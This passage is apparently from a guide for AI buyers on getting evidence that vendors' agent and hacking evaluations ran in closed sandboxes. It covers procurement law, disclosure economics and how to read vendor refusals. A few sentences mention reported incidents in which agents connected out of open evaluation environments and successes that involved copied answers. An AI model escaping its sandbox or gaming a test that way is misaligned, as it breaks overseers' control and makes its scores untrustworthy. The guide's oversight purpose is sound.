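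Accreditation to this standard covers particular test methods. A laboratory that measures lead in water can check its method on samples with a known lead content, but no reference model has a known hacking ability. Evaluation tasks and harnesses also change too quickly for an accreditation body to approve each one easily. Isolation tests are better candidates for accreditation because a tester can deliberately open a connection and see whether the method detects it. Accrediting those tests would give buyers more confidence in the sandbox without implying that anyone had validated the score.

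### Laws and public procurement

Several new laws and policies deal with AI evaluation, but most direct the evidence to governments, auditors or the developer itself.

| Law or policy | Status in November 2026 | Who receives the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GSA clause for US federal contracts | In effect since October 19; formal rulemaking to follow | Federal agencies, mostly about the model they are using |
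| US budget office memoranda on AI purchasing | Current guidance for federal agencies | Federal agencies, with broad room to ask for more |
| California AB 1405 | Signed; auditor registry due by January 1, 2029 | The audited company |
| California SB 813 | Signed; first state actions due by January 1, 2028 | A state agency and the Legislature |
| White House accord | Signed September 29; voluntary | No promised customer report among the measures in press accounts |
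| EU AI Act | General-purpose model duties in effect since August 2025 | The EU's AI Office, with less detail for companies that build on the model |

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US agencies, issued its clause in September. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it remains policy until the GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule. The clause lets agencies run automated assessments of the model for safety and truthfulness and suspend its use at any time. The contractor has seven days to report any change that materially weakens safeguards. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* adds that agencies must be able to obtain a summary of the steps an AI agent records while it works.

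However, an agency is unlikely to learn through the clause that an old evaluation ran in an open sandbox. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), a contractor must report an incident if it affects a model used in the contract and may affect the security of government data. A faulty evaluation before the sale would rarely meet both conditions. Discovering that an old score was wrong isn't a change to the model either. The contractor's duties extend only to subcontractors that handle government data, which an outside evaluator usually doesn't.

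A federal agency's best option is therefore to run its own tests of the model, and TAIRC reports that the budget office's Memorandum M-25-22 encourages this. For continuing independent evaluation, the memorandum recommends data that resembles the agency's real work and that the vendor has not seen. If the vendor runs the tests, the memorandum says the results should be detailed enough for others to verify or reproduce when practicable. Of the measures in the table, this last provision comes closest to a right to know the conditions behind a result, although people could disagree about what "when practicable" means.

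A second memorandum, M-26-04, requires agencies to obtain an acceptable-use policy, available model or system cards, user resources and a way to give feedback. Agencies may request more, so they can also ask for a run record. The memorandum advises against demanding model weights where practicable, but almost none of the requests listed above involve weights.

California's two laws mainly regulate the people who assess AI. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that auditors will have to register before conducting certain "covered" audits from 2029. They will also have to follow independence rules and give the audited company a signed, dated report. A buyer will be able to look up the auditor and ask the developer for the report, but the bill's digest doesn't mention a right for customers to receive it. A hacking evaluation also may not count as a covered audit.

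SB 813 creates a process for the state to designate independent verification organisations to assess AI risks. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) says these organisations will report each year to the state agency and the Legislature. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary, so a developer can decline an assessment. MLex (2026) regards the two laws as a first step towards audit requirements. For now, CIO Dive notes, companies may seek independent testing themselves.

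A vendor may also cite Illinois' SB 315. The buyer should ask whether it is in force and which provision, if any, gives customers a report.

At the federal level, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on September 29. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). A signatory could share the auditor's findings with its customers, but a buyer who wants them should have the contract require it. Executive Order 14409, signed in June, offers buyers even less. According to ComplexDiscovery, it sets up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary early-access framework for government.

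Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must document their evaluation methods and results for the AI Office. Companies that build a model into their own AI systems receive separate documents about its capabilities, limitations and technical requirements, but the Act doesn't require these to include evaluation results or test conditions. A business that only uses a finished chatbot isn't entitled to these documents.

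The Act entitles users of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to more information. The provider must supply instructions that include the system's tested accuracy. An amendment that took effect in July postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### What small buyers can realistically get

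A company with 20 subscriptions is unlikely to persuade a frontier developer to change its contract. It can expect public documents and, with some persistence, written answers to the first four requests. It may get a summary of an audit or an isolation test if the vendor has already prepared one. It probably won't be allowed to inspect logs or get its own fault-notice clause.

Small buyers benefit when a large customer gets the evidence first. A government or bank may persuade a developer to prepare a table of network policies, which the developer can then send to other customers with little extra work. A small buyer can therefore ask the vendor what evaluation evidence it already gives other customers and request the same. A reseller with a large contract may also be able to obtain terms for all its customers.

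Buyers who want evidence about the same runs can request it jointly and split the cost. Suppose 50 hospitals want to know whether a model's published safety tests ran in closed sandboxes. If an independent reader charges $40,000, each hospital pays $800, and the developer deals with one reader instead of 50 inspection teams. A trade association could organise the request and choose the reader. Its members should take legal advice before agreeing to boycott a vendor, because competition law may restrict such agreements.

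Standard questionnaires save work for buyers and vendors, but vague questions produce weak evidence. A vendor that answers yes to "Do you isolate your evaluation environments?" may be describing only what it intends to do. Buyers can get better evidence by asking the vendor to attach the effective network policy and the date of the isolation test for each published result involving an agent. The questionnaire should allow "not known" as an answer, because a vendor without the records may otherwise guess. The Cloud Security Alliance could help many buyers at once by adding evaluation environments, including those run by partners, to its check on audit scope.

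Small organisations can also influence the terms that governments negotiate. The GSA received over 75 comments on its clause this summer and made several changes. FedScoop found that one new definition resembled a suggestion from Jessica Tillipman, a procurement specialist at George Washington University. The formal rulemaking will include another public comment period, when buyers could ask the GSA to require notice of faults in published evaluations. Such a rule would bind only federal contractors, but a developer that set up a process for giving this notice could offer it to other customers at little extra cost.

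Government buyers could also share contract terms that have worked. TAIRC cites a review of 13 AI purchases at four agencies by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor. The agencies weren't systematically collecting lessons learned, which left them less prepared to reuse effective terms, such as those on testing. A public collection of clauses from past contracts would especially help small buyers, who could ask for wording the vendor's lawyers had already approved.

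## What a refusal to provide evidence shows

A buyer who asks a vendor for evidence will often get less than it asked for, and must then decide how far to believe the published result. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that buyers should assume the worst about a seller who stays silent.

### Why silence can be bad news

The argument needs five premises:

1. The seller knows how good its product is, and buyers know that it knows.
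2. The seller can prove the quality at no cost.
3. The seller can keep quiet but can't fake the proof.
4. The seller gains whenever buyers think better of the product.
5. Buyers understand all this and interpret silence accordingly.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument with a game. One player, the sender, sees a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either reports it truthfully or leaves the report blank. The other player, the receiver, guesses the number. Receivers earn more for accurate guesses, and senders earn more when the guess is high.

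Suppose every sender left the report blank. The receiver's best guess would be 3, the average, so senders with a 4 or a 5 would do better by reporting. Once they report, blanks come only from senders with a 1, 2 or 3, and the best guess falls to 2. Senders with a 3 now gain by reporting, which lowers the best guess to 1.5, so senders with a 2 report as well. Only senders with a 1 still leave the report blank, so a receiver who sees a blank should guess 1.

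Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for AI evaluations, every vendor with a closed sandbox would show buyers its network policy, and buyers could conclude that any vendor who refused had an open sandbox.

### When silence means less

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) examines what happens when disclosure has a cost. Suppose a sender in the game loses the equivalent of 1.2 points by reporting. Senders with a 5 or a 4 still report, but the process stops there, because blanks now average 2 and a sender with a 3 would have only 1.8 left after reporting. A blank can therefore come from a sender with a 3, the middle of the range.

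Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) considers senders who may have no evidence to disclose. Suppose half the senders never see their number, and receivers can't tell which half. These senders have to leave the report blank, and their numbers average 3. Senders who know they have a 1 or a 2 can hide among them by also leaving the report blank, so a receiver's best guess for the number behind a blank report is about 2.6.

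Both exceptions apply to AI evaluations. Matching firewall rules to thousands of runs takes staff time, and some people could use the records to cause harm. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that details of a model's safeguards could help people get around them. A developer may also have no evidence to provide, or may not know the answer, as when neither company knew that the Irregular environments were connected.

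The premise that sellers always gain by looking better is also doubtful. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, and all five finished in the middle of the ranking. The researchers suggest that major companies want to avoid an especially low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. A vendor whose customers never ask about its sandboxes gains almost nothing by proving that they were closed.

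The argument also assumes that disclosures are hard to fake, but a vendor can easily make a false claim in an email. If buyers penalise silence but accept "yes, the environment was isolated" without evidence, vendors will learn to send that sentence whether or not it is true.

### Do people draw the inference?

In the experiment, senders reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their predictions were correct. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough when a number was withheld, so senders with low numbers had good reason to withhold them.

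Buyers of AI models get very little feedback of this kind, because they rarely find out what a withheld log contained. A VoxEU column about the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence".

However, every sender in the game knew the number and could report it for free. A buyer who has read the theory could make the opposite mistake and treat every refusal as a confession. To avoid both mistakes, the buyer has to estimate how often honest, careful vendors refuse.

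### How far a refusal should lower confidence

Suppose a buyer thinks there is an 80% chance that a vendor's test conditions were sound, meaning that they were as the vendor stated. The table shows 100 such vendors in two imaginary markets. The refusal rates are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

| | Sound vendors usually comply | Nearly everyone refuses |
|---|---|---|
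| Vendors with sound conditions | 80 | 80 |
| How many of them refuse | 24 (30%) | 72 (90%) |
| Vendors with unsound conditions | 20 | 20 |
| How many of them refuse | 16 (80%) | 19 (95%) |
| Chance of sound conditions after a refusal | 24 ÷ 40 = 60% | 72 ÷ 91 ≈ 79% |

The same refusal lowers the buyer's confidence by 20 percentage points in one market and by about one point in the other. A refusal is therefore informative only where vendors whose evaluation conditions are sound usually provide the evidence.

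Compliance is informative in both markets. In the market where nearly all vendors refuse, nine of the 100 comply, and eight of those nine have sound conditions. A vendor that offers its records there deserves some credit even before the buyer reads them, although the records matter much more.

Sometimes the best way to interpret a refusal is to compare it with the vendor's other disclosures. If a vendor supplies the network policy for nine published results but refuses to for the tenth, general secrecy can't explain the refusal, and the buyer should ask how that evaluation differed.

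Several refusals may be no more informative than one. Applying the 30% and 80% rates again after a second refusal, which would lower the probability from 60% to 36%, is right only if the vendor decided each request separately. A vendor whose lawyers forbid sharing any evaluation record will refuse ten requests for the same reason, so the buyer learns nothing new after the first refusal.

### What companies disclose now

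The most relevant public evidence comes from indexes that score what AI companies publish. These indexes don't measure how vendors answer private requests from customers, who may get more information under a confidentiality agreement.

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of transparency. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made the criteria for several indicators stricter, which may account for some of the fall.

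Wan and colleagues found that companies usually published some evaluation results but often explained little about their methods and gave too little detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. The definitions of the index's 100 indicators don't mention whether the test environment was isolated, so even IBM's score is not evidence of a closed sandbox. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) notes that the index measures what a company discloses, not how good its model is.

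Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* attributes the differences in transparency between companies mainly to how much each one chooses to prioritise it, rather than to incentives across the industry. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index also scored considerably higher. This suggests that a company often stays silent out of habit or to save effort, whatever its test conditions were.

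Developers disclose even less about AI agents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found no published internal safety results for 25 and no information about third-party testing for 23. They recorded "none found" when they could find no public information and "none" only when they had confirmed that something didn't exist. Buyers should keep the same distinction in their notes, or a colleague may later read a missing document as proof that nobody ran a test.

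The research firm SemiAnalysis studied 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies from 2021 to September 2026. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, only 31 releases (3.6%) had published safety results, and only nine had them by launch. The figure is low partly because SemiAnalysis counted each size and version separately and did not let a main model's results cover its variants. SemiAnalysis also warned that failing to find a result doesn't prove that nobody ran a test.

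Companies' written commitments don't necessarily make up for missing evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Amazon's safety framework 0% for having third parties repeat tests of its safeguards and 21% for the transparency of its evaluation results. Amazon promises to publish "information about" its evaluations, but a short summary could satisfy that promise. Companies can also weaken their commitments. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

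Good general safety ratings are weak evidence about a particular sandbox. Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Anthropic led five of the six domains in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, published in early July 2026. About three weeks later, Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in Irregular's environments.

For sandbox records, current practice is probably closer to the market where nearly everyone refuses, so a refusal to share an egress record should lower a buyer's confidence only slightly for now. By contrast, leading developers routinely publish system cards, so one that refused to say whether anyone had tested its new model would stand out. If several large vendors start publishing their network policies, a refusal to share one will become much more informative than it is today.

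### Five answers to a request

Vendors often use phrases such as "not available at this time", which could mean almost anything. The buyer can ask a follow-up question:

> For each item you have not supplied, please tell us whether you hold it but will not share it, nobody kept it, another organisation holds it, or it contains information you need to protect. If another organisation holds it, please name the organisation and say when you asked for it. If you need to protect information, please say what kind it is and whether an independent reader could see it.

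"We will not share it" usually implies that the record exists, though the buyer should confirm this. The refusal alone reveals very little, because a vendor with excellent logs may have a blanket policy against sharing them. It is more informative if the vendor also rejects both redaction and review by an independent reader. Those options remove most of the risk of disclosure, so confidentiality becomes a weaker explanation for the refusal.

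"We do not have it" can be the most damaging answer, even when it is honest. A developer with no record of the effective network policy, no isolation test and no connection log cannot know whether the sandbox was closed. Its published claim rested on a plan or on what somebody believed. If the buyer's 80% estimate came mostly from that claim, the buyer should reconsider the basis for the estimate rather than just lower it.

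It matters why the evidence is missing. A developer that deleted its logs on schedule after two years may have checked them before then and may still have the results, while one that never recorded the traffic had nothing to check. The buyer should also ask about other evidence, because a dated isolation test can partly make up for a missing log.

Old records can make past incidents easier to find. Anthropic generally stores transcripts of its benchmark evaluations, and without them it would have had little to search when it began its review. It identified its first three incidents the next day.

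If a developer says the evaluator holds the evidence, that is a reason to wait, provided the developer has asked the evaluator for it. As the evaluator's customer, the developer can usually request the record or permit its release, much as Anthropic permitted its employees to share confidential information with METR. A buyer can reasonably allow 30 days. If the evaluator then refuses or admits that it kept no record, the buyer should treat that as the answer to its request.

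A vendor may say that a record would reveal hazardous or customer information, and this is often true of part of it. Evaluators may also need to withhold material, such as test questions about cybersecurity, which Bucknall and colleagues note may contain dangerous information. But a list of permitted destinations rarely contains hazardous information, and the number of excluded runs doesn't identify a customer. If the vendor supplies everything except the sensitive parts, the buyer has little reason to discount the result. If the vendor withholds a whole log because it contains one password, the buyer should treat that as "we will not share it".

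A refusal to disclose the exact model version is harder to judge. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that a precise description could reveal technical details, so they suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that conveys nothing else. They also note that a developer may prefer to be vague so that it can submit one version for testing and sell another. A vendor that refuses to provide even an arbitrary identifier therefore needs a reason other than trade secrecy.

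No reply is the weakest evidence of the five. When Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, 23% responded in some form, and only four out of 30 made substantive comments. A paying customer should expect a better response than researchers get, but a request can still sit unread in a sales inbox. The buyer should send it again to a named person with a deadline. If there is still no reply, the buyer should record "no reply by December 1" rather than "vendor refused".

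### False, unsupported or unsafe?

A buyer can conclude from a refusal alone that the claim is unsupported, but not that it is false or that the product is unsafe.

The buyer would need evidence against the claim to call it false, such as a log entry showing an unexpected connection. Even in the market where sound vendors usually comply, 60% of the vendors that refuse have sound conditions, so a buyer who treated every refusal as proof of a false claim would usually be wrong.

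Inferring that a product is unsafe because a claim is false is just as uncertain. An open sandbox doesn't necessarily make a score wrong, and the product may have protections that the tested model lacked. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour it found in its first three incidents. That is the developer's own judgement, and a buyer could ask for the test behind it, but it shows why a fault in an evaluation may not affect the product. Conversely, a developer can document its evaluation perfectly and still sell a model that is dangerous for the buyer's purpose.

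Even if there is an innocent reason for the missing evidence, the result is still unsupported, and a buyer who needs assurance that an agent will stay within its instructions doesn't have it. The buyer should make the same decision it would have made if the vendor had never published the result.

### Would vendors stop keeping records?

One objection to penalising vendors that disclose problems is that it discourages them from keeping records. Suppose Vendor A keeps detailed logs, discovers that a sandbox was open and tells its customers, while Vendor B keeps no logs and says nothing. If buyers leave A for B, other vendors will learn that logs are a liability, and their lawyers may well advise deleting logs early.

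Buyers should treat missing records as worse than a fault that the vendor found, disclosed and corrected. Otherwise, vendors have a reason not to keep or share records. A result with a disclosed fault can also be more useful than one with missing records. Suppose two vendors each report 60 successes in 100 runs. Vendor A's logs show that eight of the successes involved copied answers, so its unaided score is between 52% and 60%. Vendor B can't say how many of its successes involved copying, so its unaided score could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

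If buyers were lenient towards "we do not have it", vendors with embarrassing logs would start giving that answer too, and could pass for vendors that really have no records, like the informed senders with low numbers in Dye's version of the game. A contractual duty to keep records makes this harder, because the vendor then has to produce the record or admit a breach. Independent readers also make disclosure easier, so buyers who arrange both can make a refusal much more informative than it is today.

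Software engineers have a related practice, the blameless postmortem, in which a team works out how a failure happened without punishing whoever made the mistake. Anthropic refers to this practice and says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Buyers can apply the idea by promising not to end a contract over the first fault that a vendor reports promptly, as long as the vendor identifies and corrects the affected results. The promise shouldn't cover faults the vendor concealed. It also shouldn't last forever, because a vendor that reports the same open connection three times has shown that its repairs don't work.

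### What to do after an unsatisfactory answer

A buyer can give the result less weight, run its own tests, limit what the model may do, or not buy. It can combine these choices, and the right mix depends on what it could lose.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to give an agent full or read-only access to its production systems. Full access would be worth $200,000 if the vendor's test conditions were sound and would cost $600,000 on average if they weren't. Read-only access would be worth $20,000 either way. If the chance of sound conditions is 79%, full access has an expected value of $32,000 and is the better choice. At 60%, it has an expected loss of $120,000, so read-only access is better. These figures are invented, but a buyer can substitute its own rough estimates. If the same option is better at both probabilities, the missing evidence doesn't affect the decision and isn't worth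 a long argument with the vendor.

The buyer's own tests can cover ordinary tasks and the product's current safeguards, but usually not the model's hacking ability with safeguards removed. Outside results may fill part of this gap. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) doing worst. Such results let a buyer compare products without the vendor's cooperation, but they don't show whether the vendor's original sandbox was closed. The buyer should also ask the tracker's operators about their own test conditions.

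Not buying makes sense mainly when a better-documented product exists or the buyer can manage without one. If every vendor refuses the same request, switching vendors won't help, and limiting the agent's permissions will usually reduce the risk more.

| Answer | Published result | Own tests | Deployment | When not to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We will not share it", and similar vendors also refuse | Treat it as unsupported, with little extra suspicion | Test the tasks that matter most | Limit access wherever a mistake would be expensive | Only if the use can't go ahead safely without this evidence |
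| "We will not share it", but similar vendors comply | Discount it heavily | Test before signing, and look for outside results | Read-only access until an independent reader has seen the records | The vendor also refuses an independent reader, and a rival offers better evidence |
| "We do not have it" | Disregard it unless other evidence, such as a dated isolation test, supports it | Ask the vendor to repeat the evaluation with records, and test ordinary tasks meanwhile | Limited access until the repeat is complete | The vendor won't keep records in future, and errors could cause large losses |
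| "The evaluator holds it" | Suspend judgement until an agreed date | Optional while waiting | Start with limited access | Decide after the date, using the evaluator's answer |
| "It would reveal hazardous or customer information" | Discount it little if the rest of the record arrives; otherwise treat it as "we will not share it" | Test whatever the missing part leaves uncertain | Limit only the uses that depend on the missing part | The vendor rejects redaction and an independent reader for a result the buyer can't do without |
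| No reply after a second request | Treat it as unsupported | Test before signing | Limited access, with a named contact for incidents | The buyer would need the vendor's help in an emergency and can't reach anyone now |
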